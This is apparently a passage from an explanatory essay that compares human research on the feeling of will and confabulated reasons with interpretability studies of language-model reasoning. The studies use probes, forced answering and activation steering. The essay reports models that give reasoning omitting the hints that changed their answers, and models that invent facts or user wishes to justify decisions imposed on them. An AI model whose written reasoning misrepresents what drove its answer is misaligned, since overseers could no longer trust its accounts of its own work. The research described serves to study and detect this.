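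Inference is unlikely to be the whole explanation of the feeling. The main rival theory, the comparator model, holds that the brain predicts what a movement will feel like and compares the prediction with the sensations that follow. A match produces the sense of being in control. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism Linking Aging and the Sense of Agency* points out that inference after the event does not easily explain why sensations people produce themselves feel weaker than the same sensations from outside. This weakening makes it hard to tickle yourself. The helping-hands experiments largely removed such bodily signals, so they show how people judge without them. In ordinary life, Maria has both these signals and the evidence used in inference to tell her whether she moved her arm.

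The philosopher Tim Bayne has also questioned whether there is a single feeling of conscious will. Feeling that I am doing something differs from feeling that my thought is making it happen. A person who is reading may scratch her ear without first thinking about it and still feel that she did it. If so, the feeling of doing something does not require a matching thought, and the theory may apply only to the narrower feeling that a thought caused the act.

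### When the feeling and the act come apart

Wegner collected many cases in which people act without feeling that they willed the act. In alien hand syndrome, which follows certain kinds of brain damage, a hand carries out complicated actions that its owner doesn't intend. One patient's left hand groped for nearby objects and pulled at her clothes, and she slept with the arm tied down. People under hypnosis often say that an arm rose by itself. In the nineteenth century, people at séances rested their hands on a table and felt it move, which they attributed to spirits. The physicist Michael Faraday put force gauges between the hands and the table and found that the hands were pushing it.

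A similar error occurred in facilitated communication, in which a helper steadied the hand of someone with a communication disorder so that the person could type. The helpers were sincere, but they were producing the messages themselves. Wegner and Fuller imitated this in the laboratory by asking students to sense a partner's tiny finger movements and press "yes" or "no" on the partner's behalf in reply to easy questions. The partner was a confederate who heard no questions. The students still answered 87% of the questions correctly, and gave the partner 37% of the credit. According to the theory, the partner was another plausible cause of the answers, which weakened the students' feeling that the answers were their own.

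People can also make the opposite error and feel responsible for something they didn't do. This happened in the I Spy and helping hands experiments, and it may happen when gamblers throw dice in a special way. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind's Self-Portrait* describes experiments by Wegner and colleagues on belief in voodoo, in which people were more likely to feel they had harmed someone if the researchers had led them to think ill of that person.

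These cases show that people can feel they willed an act they didn't produce, or produce an act without feeling they willed it, but not how often this happens. Most involve brain damage, trickery or unusual situations in which it is hard to tell what is causing what. Nahmias (2002), in a critical review of Wegner's book *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), accepts the findings but says they come mostly from marginal situations.

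### Inventing reasons

People can also be wrong about why they acted. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often can't observe the processes behind their own choices, and instead explain them using general beliefs about what makes people act. In one of their studies, shoppers said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

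Split-brain patients are a more dramatic example. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains to treat epilepsy, so researchers could show a picture to only one half. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of one patient's brain, which controlled speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. The patient then picked out matching pictures, a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The shovel matched the snow, which the speaking half had not seen. When asked about the choices, the patient immediately explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

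Healthy people do something similar. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in 2005 and called the effect choice blindness. They showed pairs of face photographs to 120 people and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

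Participants noticed the switch immediately on only 13% of these trials. Counting those who said later that something had seemed wrong, the figure was at most 26%. On the remaining trials, people explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. Some praised features that only this face had, such as earrings, which could not have been why they chose the other one. Their explanations were about as detailed and confident as the ones they gave for their real choices. (Language models, too, will justify an answer that researchers have imposed on them.)

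Choice blindness also occurs with opinions that matter to people. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed two statements in a survey on moral questions after people had filled it in. When participants then read out and discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view.

This is strong evidence that a fluent, sincere explanation need not describe what produced a choice. But these people were explaining choices they had already made. If Maria weighs up two job offers for a week and then accepts one, her later account of why may be unreliable, but the week of thinking may still have determined which job she took. To show that it didn't, researchers would have to change or prevent the deliberation and find that she made the same choice. The face experiment was not designed to test this, and people had little to deliberate about when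 they chose.

### From "sometimes wrong" to "never a cause"

According to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, people see research on the experience of acting as a threat to free will largely because it suggests that this experience is sometimes an illusion. The argument from these illusions to the conclusion that conscious will never causes action has two steps, and Wegner defended the first in his 2004 reply to critics in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*.

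Wegner argued there that if the feeling of will can be mistaken, we must conclude it is never correct. If we directly perceived our thoughts causing our actions, he reasoned, the feeling should be right every time. To explain a feeling that is only sometimes right, we would need one mental system for truly willed acts, another for acts with a misleading feeling of will, and a third to switch between them. He thought it simpler to suppose that one system produces actions and another, running alongside it, estimates which are ours.

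Wegner's simpler picture is plausible, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. A system that estimates can be right most of the time, and in the same reply Wegner says that this one often is. The same visual system lets Maria see that two lines are equal and misleads her when someone draws arrowheads on the ends. The errors show that the feeling of will is fallible, and perhaps that it isn't a direct perception of causes, but it could still usually be accurate.

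The second step goes from the feeling to the causes of action, and here Wegner agreed with the critics. He distinguished the "phenomenal will", the feeling, from the "empirical will", the actual influence of a person's conscious thoughts on what they do. He wrote that his book was about the feeling and that thought can of course cause action, but added that nobody had yet shown scientifically that conscious thought is necessary for action. This position is much milder than calling it an error to believe that our thoughts cause our actions, and it means that I Spy and the other illusions give no direct support to inertness.

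Wegner and Wheatley had other evidence for the stronger view, mainly Libet's experiments and research by John Bargh and others on complex behaviour that people carry out without conscious thought. Both are less persuasive now than in 1999. The accumulator model gives another explanation of the readiness potential, and in 2012 Doyen and colleagues failed to replicate one of Bargh's best-known results, in which reading words associated with old age made people walk more slowly.

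Mele objects to the way Wegner generalises from automatic actions. Wegner presents a choice between treating them as oddities and treating them as the basic form of all action, with the feeling of will as an extra. Mele sees no need to choose, because different actions can have different kinds of causes. Someone at a séance may push a table without intending to, but this tells us little about how Maria came to accept a job.

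Sternberg (2004), in *Is the illusion of conscious will an illusion?*, similarly accuses Wegner of going beyond the data, and thinks psychology should pay more attention to common sense. Wegner replied that common sense had also been wrong about the sun. Ainslie (2004), in *The self is virtual, the will is not illusory*, argues that our sense of owning our actions may well be an illusion, but that the will has other functions that are not.

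Nahmias thinks Wegner wants to have it both ways, calling conscious will an illusion while keeping an important place for it in our lives. Wegner compared the feeling of will to a ship's compass, which shows the pilot where the ship is heading but doesn't steer it. On this view, the feeling helps us keep track of what we have done, though it doesn't produce the act it accompanies. If Maria feels that she deliberately hurt a friend, she may feel guilty, apologise and behave differently next time.

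The comparison implies that the feeling can have effects, because a ship's pilot steers by the compass. If the feeling of having willed one act changes later acts, it is not epiphenomenal overall, even if it always comes too late to influence the act it is about.

### Do conscious plans change what people do?

The best evidence that conscious thought affects action comes from experiments on planning. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied implementation intentions, his term for specific plans about when, where and how to do something. In a 1997 study with Veronika Brandstätter, students agreed to write a report on how they had spent Christmas Eve and to send it in within two days. The researchers asked half of them to decide when and where they would write it. About three-quarters of these students finished on time, compared with a third of the others.

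In a later study, hospital patients withdrawing from opiates agreed to write a short CV by the end of the day. Some planned when and where they would write it, and others planned when and where they would have lunch. Eighty percent of those who planned the writing finished the CV, and none of the others did. Both groups made a plan, so the difference can't have come from simply making one. In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of implementation intentions and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. An effect that size means the average person with a specific plan does better than about 74% of people without one.

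Mele uses these studies against the claim that conscious intentions do nothing. The researchers chose at random who would form a specific plan, so something about forming it must have made people more likely to act. A sceptic can reply that the brain activity underlying the plan produced this effect, and that being conscious of the plan added nothing. The studies can't exclude this, because researchers can't separate the two. But a sceptic could say the same of any mental state. This is an old philosophical problem about how minds relate to brains, and neither Libet's timings nor Wegner's illusions make it harder.

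With these plans, a conscious decision can also influence an act that the person has little feeling of willing. Gollwitzer proposed that once someone has tied an action to a cue, the cue can trigger it automatically. Wegner and Wheatley themselves cite this as an example of acting without a sense of volition. Suppose Maria decides at lunch that she will start reading her novel as soon as she has washed up that evening. When the time comes, she picks up the book without thinking about it. By Wegner's account, she should have little feeling of willing this, because no thought about the book came just before the act. Yet if she hadn't made the conscious decision at lunch, she might well have watched a film instead.

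## Can a model's answer be read and changed before it writes its reasoning?

Researchers can test how a model's written reasoning affects its answer by deleting or rewriting that reasoning. They can also examine the model's activations before it writes any reasoning. The early experiments worked only with the text and gave researchers reason to doubt that the reasoning explained the models' answers.

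### Doubts about written reasoning

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to models' prompts. The cues changed some of the answers, and the models wrote plausible reasoning for the new answers without mentioning the cues. Newer models do this too. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, cites a 2025 finding by Yanda Chen and colleagues that models trained to reason at length mentioned the hints they had used only 25 to 39% of the time.

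In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model needs its reasoning to reach its answer. They call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is already guaranteed. To detect this, they cut the reasoning short after each sentence and made the model answer at once, a method that later researchers call forced answering. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all of them, it didn't need the remaining sentences to reach that answer.

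They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning, and in one example this clearly affected the answer. The question said that 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four, and asked what percentage of everyone has at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

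The effect of reasoning varied widely between tasks. It changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Without reasoning, the model got 82 to 96% of the science questions right, but only 28% of the algebra problems. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their reasoning, probably because they could answer more questions without it.

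Post-hoc reasoning need not be misleading. A good maths student may see the answer at once and then write out a valid proof. Reasoning can also help to produce an answer while leaving out something important. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. In some models, confidence in that option rose during reasoning that never acknowledged the cue. In others, confidence was high from the start and barely changed, even when the reasoning acknowledged the cue. Whether reasoning accurately explains an answer is therefore a separate question from whether it influences the answer. Inertness is the claim that reasoning has no influence on the answer, so reasoning that changes the answer counts against it even if that reasoning is misleading.

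Lewis-Lim and colleagues also compared the answers that models gave before and after reasoning. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, changed their answers in 25% of cases. Reasoning models, which are also trained to write long reasoning before they answer, did so in 24% of cases, and models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model did so in 65%. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stay the same mostly on questions where the model strongly favours one answer from the start.

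All these cues and mistakes were artificial, so models might behave better with ordinary questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models pairs of plain questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, but wrongly answered no to the second in 126 of 200. In example responses, it compared hemispheres on the first question but argued on the second that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

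Across 4,834 pairs, the share with this kind of contradiction ranged from 13.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models lean towards yes or no on certain kinds of question and then produce arguments to fit. They could partly read this leaning from the models' activations before the reasoning began. But they could not completely rule out that the wording of a question also affects which facts a model recalls.

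### Reading the answer at the end of the prompt

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso looked for the answer itself in the activations. They used five small instruction-tuned models: two from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Each model answered yes-or-no questions from four tasks:

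- **Anachronisms:** does a sentence about a historical event include something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima?
- **Social Chemistry:** is a certain action socially acceptable?
- **Sports Understanding:** is a sentence about an athlete plausible?
- **Logical Deduction:** does a statement fit a few clues about order, such as the positions of three books on a shelf?

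The prompt contained four worked examples with reasoning, and the model then wrote its own reasoning and chose option A or B. Cox and colleagues shuffled which letter stood for yes so that a probe could not succeed by predicting the letter alone. For each model and task, they used 500 questions to build a probe at every layer from the activations at the end of the prompt. They tested the probes on another 500 questions and reported the layer with the highest AUC. Picking the best layer this way makes the results look slightly better than they are, but this hardly matters when the AUC is close to 1.

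The table shows the range of AUCs across the five models and their average accuracy with and without reasoning.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 78% | 80% |
| Social Chemistry | 0.993 to 0.998 | 86% | 86% |
| Sports Understanding | 0.808 to 0.961 | 72% | 82% |
| Logical Deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 69% | 78% |

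On Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, the probes predicted the answers almost perfectly, and reasoning made little difference to accuracy. The probes did worst on Logical Deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out their answers to these questions while they write. The model in *Why2Speak* fits this explanation. It had to decide whether to join a conversation, and its decisions were also hard to predict before it reasoned. With reasoning off, it spoke up in 99% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% with reasoning on.

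The explanation doesn't fit all of Cox and colleagues' results, though. Reasoning helped almost as much on Sports Understanding as on Logical Deduction, yet the probes predicted answers much better on Sports Understanding. Within Logical Deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, with accuracy rising from 65% to 90%, and its answers were the easiest to predict, whereas Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and its answers were the hardest to predict. Weaker models' answers may be harder to predict because they are less consistent, and an early probe can't predict variation from random sampling.

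### Removing and rewriting the reasoning

Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct answers for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. So for most of these questions, the models could have reached the same answer without writing any reasoning.

Sports Understanding was one of the two exceptions. Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers on this task without its reasoning, even though the probe had predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.956. The early activations may have contained a strong leaning that the model needed reasoning to turn into an answer, or the ellipsis itself may have changed the answers. *Why2Speak* gives some support to the second explanation. It found that replacing part of the reasoning with meaningless filler changed even more decisions than cutting that part out, so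 experiments that remove reasoning can exaggerate how much its content matters.

In another test, Cox and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. The five models then changed 52 to 78% of their answers on Anachronisms and 10 to 38% on Social Chemistry. The probes had predicted the answers to both tasks almost perfectly, so contrary reasoning can change an answer even when a probe can read it in advance.

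This is evidence that the reasoning can affect the answer. On the Anachronisms task, the probe could predict the answer before the models wrote their reasoning, but the reasoning could still change that answer. It rarely did so in ordinary runs because the models' own reasoning usually supported the predicted answer.

### Steering towards the wrong answer

To test whether the probe direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered a model towards the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly. They steered at every token the model generated, at a range of strengths, and compared the results with steering in random directions.

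The probe direction changed more answers than the random directions for every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random directions disturbed them less. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso report in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, another version of the same paper, that steering changed the answer in over 50% of cases. That figure means little without the comparison to random directions, because a model that can no longer do the task will guess, and guessing between yes and no changes about half of the answers. Strong steering in random directions changed up to about half of them.

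The researchers then asked another model, GPT-5-mini, to judge the reasoning that led to the wrong answers. It looked for false statements and checked whether the answer followed from what the model had written. This gave three main types:

- **Confabulation:** the model invents a fact that supports the wrong answer. One model had correctly said that a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was implausible. Under steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible.
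- **Non-entailment:** the reasoning is true but doesn't support the answer. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.
- **Hallucination:** the reasoning contains a false statement and still doesn't support the answer.

Confabulation is the most striking because the model looks as if it started from the answer and worked back to a reason. Cox and colleagues argue that a model must reason well to find a false premise that fits, so steering can't simply have broken the model. But steering might also have changed how the model recalled facts about Messi. The model would then have reasoned sensibly from a false premise to the answer. The wrong answers that came after correct reasoning are harder to explain this way.

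Most of the reasoning was less impressive than the Messi example. In a random sample of 200 cases, the judge originally labeled 108 as hallucinations, 47 as confabulations and 40 as non-entailments. More than half of the sample was therefore muddled reasoning rather than a clever attempt to justify the answer. Hallucinations also became more common as Cox and colleagues steered harder. When they had the judge classify the 200 cases again, it gave the same label in 81.5% of them, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

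The direction may represent a general concept rather than an answer. Cox and colleagues checked which words the probe directions made more likely, and found general ideas, such as "impossible" on Anachronisms, rather than "yes" or "no". They suggest that the probes detect concepts like plausibility, which determine the answer once the model applies them to a particular question.

The results were weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The AUC before reasoning was above 0.9 on Anachronisms but considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering had almost no more effect than random directions did, even on Anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that training a model to reason makes its answers depend more on what it writes. But the method may not suit this model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of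 their steering experiments because they thought its design required a different technique.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues did find early signals they could steer in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to choose between calling a tool and replying in words. The researchers used two sets of test questions, When2Call and BFCL, which mix requests that the available tools can handle with requests they can't.

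They trained separate probes at several points, from just before the first token of reasoning to just after the last. Before the reasoning began, the best probes predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and question set and above 0.95 in three. This is not very surprising, because the model has already processed the request and the list of tools, which often make it obvious whether a tool call makes sense.

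The predictions got noticeably worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning, but they were almost perfect by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty, perhaps as a way of checking the decision. But each probe uses the activations at only one token, and a model can still use its activations from earlier tokens, so a dip doesn't show that the model has lost the information. The near-perfect predictions at the end are also to be expected. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a model's activations must contain a word's identity just before the model writes it.

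The probe reading taken before the reasoning matched the one taken at the end in over 80% of cases. Two unrelated yes-or-no readings would match about half the time, so the early reading predicted the final one well. In the remaining cases, either the early probe misread the model's initial leaning, or the leaning changed during the reasoning.

In Jo's experiment, a model may have changed its answer late in a few runs. Jo asked the model Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of the 22 runs Jo examined (68%), compared with 17% of the time for unrelated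 prompts. Those 15 included five of the six runs in which the model went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking was the model's default and that reasoning occasionally overrode it late. Six runs are too few to establish this, and the oracle's answers depended heavily on how Jo worded the question.

### Steering tool calls

To steer the models, Esakkiraja and colleagues also found a direction by subtracting averages. They added it to push a model towards a tool call and subtracted it to push the model away. The table shows how often the decision changed at the strongest setting. Each figure comes from 100 questions that the researchers had not used to find the direction.

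| Model and questions | Reasoning | Changed from tool call to no tool call | Changed from no tool call to tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | On | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | On | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | On | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | On | 58% | 79% |

The researchers steered GLM-Z1-9B much harder on BFCL than on When2Call because its activations were larger on BFCL, so its rates on the two sets are not directly comparable. As a check, they also steered both models along a direction for true and false statements from a set of logic puzzles. This direction was about as large as the tool direction but changed no decisions. The tool direction therefore has a specific effect on tool calls, although the check used only one unrelated direction.

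In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. Before the model wrote its reasoning, the probe estimated the probability of a tool call at 0.16. Without steering, the model replied that it had no way to play the song. When the researchers steered it towards a tool call, it wrote that the tool only changes the volume but that the user might mean this tool anyway, and it set the volume to 100.

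Steering a model away from a tool call changed the kind of reasoning it wrote. In one example, a user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and Qwen3-4B had a tool for finding one. With steering, it wrote almost three times as much as before, expressed doubt about whether it also needed the name of the state, and ended with a request for more details from the user.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classify how steering changed the reasoning. The two classifications agreed for 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts or wishes that the user had never expressed. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it. The classifications also agreed for 27 cases in which steering stopped a tool call, and in 18 of these the change was extra hesitation.

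The models wrote justifications for decisions that the researchers had imposed on them, much as people in the choice blindness experiments explained choices they hadn't made. The type of justification may depend mostly on the task. When no suitable tool exists, a model can hardly justify a tool call without making something up. The easiest way to justify not using a suitable tool is to call the request unclear.

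Steering sometimes changed a model's reasoning substantially without changing its decision. When Qwen3-4B was asked about the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state, steering made it write more than three times as much, mostly about whether the tool accepted states or only cities, but it made the same tool call as it had without steering. In such cases the extra reasoning didn't affect the decision. But steering produced that extra reasoning, so these cases don't show that the model's normal reasoning has no effect.

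### What steering at every token can show

These steering experiments show that the probes found something that can affect the answer. It is much less clear that the experiments changed a decision that existed before the reasoning.

Cox and colleagues started steering only after the end of the prompt, so the activations from which they had predicted the answer did not change. They changed later activations, using a direction they had found earlier. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered while the model processed the prompt and at every token afterwards. Neither experiment tested the effect of changing only the early signal.

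Suppose Maria's flatmate keeps telling her to watch the film, from the moment she sits down until she picks up the remote. If she watches it, the first remark might have settled her choice, the repeated remarks might have affected how she weighed the options, or the last one might have changed her mind as she reached for the remote. To find out which, the flatmate would have to speak at only one of these times. Researchers could likewise intervene at only one point as a model produces its answer.

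| Where researchers add the direction | What a changed answer would show |
|---|---|
| Only at the last token of the prompt | A change before the reasoning can carry through to the answer |
| Only during the reasoning | A change while the model writes can affect the answer |
| Only at the answer | The direction can tip the final choice, whatever the model has written |
| At every token | At least one of these, but not which |

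Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their steering may partly have acted directly on the final choice of answer, which makes the cases of non-entailment hard to interpret. Gemma 2 2B may have answered "no" despite its own correct reasoning about the limes because an early answer bypassed that reasoning, or because they were still steering it towards "no" when it answered. They suggest stopping the steering just before the model answers, which would show whether the direction can work without acting at the answer itself. To test the early signal, researchers would also have to avoid steering during the reasoning.

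The invented facts appeared before the answer, so they are better evidence that steering affected the reasoning and not just the final choice. However, the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, which could have produced them even if the model hadn't settled on an answer beforehand.

Qwen3-4B's results also suggest that much of the effect built up during the reasoning. Steering changed its decisions more often with reasoning on than with it off (49% versus 18% in one comparison). If the early signal alone fixed the decision, turning reasoning off should have made little difference. The reasoning may have amplified the steering, or the longer response may have given the researchers more tokens to steer. In either case, the decision could still be influenced while the model was writing.

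### Forecasts with and without reasoning

Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the activations alone and comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), using models that the company Eternis had trained to forecast real events, such as where a court hearing would take place. The prompts usually included news articles. The model reasoned, then gave a short answer and an estimated probability that it was right.

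The researchers first checked whether the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter model reflected the articles that influenced its forecasts. They removed one article at a time, 1,303 times in all. In 460 cases, this moved the model's stated probability by more than 0.05. In 107 of these (23%), removing the article changed the forecast without detectably changing the reasoning, which differed no more than it would have between two runs of the same prompt.

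The influence of false evidence was much more visible in the model's text. When Sarfati and colleagues inserted a misleading article, the model relied on it and cited it for 81% of the questions, and relied on it without mentioning it for only 2.5%. Missing evidence may be harder to detect in the text because the model has nothing to cite. The model can also reach a different forecast by weighting much the same arguments differently.

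Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether its answer would turn out to be correct, rather than what the answer would be. The AUC was already about 0.76 at the end of the prompt. When the researchers removed or inserted an article, a probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases. The probes tracked changes in the forecast much better than the wording of the reasoning did. However, the researchers did not steer the model, so we can't tell whether the activations the probes used affected its forecasts.

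The comparison with and without reasoning used a 32-billion-parameter model. For each question, the model was given an empty reasoning section and made to answer immediately ten times, and it was allowed to reason freely another ten times. On the main set of 302 questions, the immediate answer matched the most common answer after reasoning 67% of the time. On two sets of questions from Al Jazeera, the figures were 64% and 56%. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning.

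Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins. That fairly describes about two-thirds of the answers in the main set. Even for these, a final answer that matches the early one doesn't prove that the model had settled on it in advance. If Maria makes a snap choice on Monday and reaches the same choice on Tuesday after an hour's thought, the hour may have been unnecessary, but she might still have chosen differently if she had thought of a good objection.

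The remaining third is hard to interpret because the model's answers vary between runs even when it reasons, so some mismatches between immediate and reasoned answers could be due to chance. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of runs that gave the most common answer to a question fell from 66% to 30% as the researchers raised the temperature.

Reasoning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 percentage points. The improvement was small whether the model's immediate answers were concentrated on one possibility or spread over many. When they were very spread out, the prompt rarely contained the right answer, and reasoning could not supply the missing information. Sarfati and colleagues used this pattern to decide when the model could skip its reasoning, which cut token use by 30 to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

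Reasoning can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. Of the answers that were wrong at first, reasoning corrected only 4% and left 72% unchanged. It replaced the remaining 24% or so with different wrong answers, a change that doesn't affect accuracy.

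## When does a model settle on an answer while it reasons?

Comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning shows whether they differ, but not when the answer changed. To find out when, researchers use a method from Lanham and colleagues, making the model answer at many points in its reasoning. Models often settle on their final answer well before they stop writing, but how early varies widely between questions, models and studies.

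### Forced answering and the commitment point

The method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question in the normal way, and the researchers keep its reasoning.
2. They split the reasoning into sentences or paragraphs.
3. They give the model the question and only the first sentence, then add the marker that normally ends its reasoning and the beginning of an answer, such as "The final answer is". The model now has to answer straight away.
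4. They repeat this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on, and once with no reasoning at all.

Suppose a model writes eight sentences about a multiple-choice question and gives these forced answers:

| Sentences of reasoning so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | B | C | B | B | D | D | D | D |

The model's forced answer changes three times, and the last change, which comes with the fifth sentence, is the commitment point. The model writes three more sentences, but its forced answer stays the same. Researchers can identify the commitment point only once they know that no later change followed.

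The single C may be only a brief change. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports about three such changes per response on multiple-choice and maths questions. Its method filters them out by accepting a new answer only after it has lasted for several sentences.

*Drop the Act* (2026) defines commitment differently, dating it from the first forced answer that is correct. If B is the correct answer in the example, the model committed by this definition before it wrote anything, even though it later switched to D and got the question wrong. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls this kind of failure harmful overthinking. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) avoids the confusion by separately measuring, at each cut, whether the model can answer correctly now and whether its answer stays correct at every later cut.

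Forced answering also doesn't always produce an answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that some models, when researchers cut them off very early, keep reasoning in the space meant for the answer. A model that does answer might still have gone on to consider other options if allowed to continue.

In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) let the model finish its reasoning many times from the same point, instead of forcing an answer there, and count the answers it reaches. This measures which answers the reasoning is likely to reach, which isn't the same as what the model can answer immediately. A model that always multiplies 17 by 24 correctly would reach 408 in every continuation, even if it couldn't give that answer without writing out the multiplication.

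### How often does the answer change?

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* applies forced answering to four kinds of task. In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries. In the other 68%, the model gave the same answer before reasoning as at the end. The model wrote an average of about 760 more tokens after the last change, though this average seems to cover only the queries in which the answer changed. Both the 32% and the 760-token figures appear to ignore brief changes in the answer.

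The results for the four tasks were very different:

| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changed, ignoring brief flips | Average number of changes, counting all | Average number of changes, ignoring brief flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of several tools | 99% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67% | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Maths problems with a numerical answer | 24% | 7.15 | 1.64 |

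The model almost never changed its choice of tool, which fits Esakkiraja and colleagues' finding that probes can predict a decision to use a tool before the reasoning begins. On maths problems, it changed its answer about three-quarters of the time. The overall figure of 32% depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The sample had twice as many tool choices as maths problems, and reversing that ratio would have made early answers look much less common.

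An answer that never changes may still be a guess. In the paper's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-level questions, the model's answer never changed on 49% of questions, ignoring brief flips, but the model got only 5% of all the questions right. On problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it got 73% right, but its answer stayed the same throughout on only 27%. Reasoning seems to change answers most often when a question is too hard to answer immediately but the model can still solve it. When a question is far too hard, the model may start with a guess, and its reasoning may produce nothing that changes it.

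### Does the text show when the model has settled?

A model might settle on an answer early and say so, or it might go on writing as if the question were still open. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its reasoning:

- **A probe** predicted the answer from the model's activations up to that point.
- **Forced answering** showed what the model would answer if it had to stop there.
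- **A reader** saw only the text. This was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which said which option the first model seemed to be heading for, or that it was too early to tell. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, each with four options per question. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recalling facts. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to work out.

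A probe that used the activations at a single token did little better than guessing. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, it was right 32% of the time, averaged over the reasoning, while a probe that could combine activations from all the tokens so far was right 88% of the time. The model evidently doesn't keep its answer in a readable form at every token.

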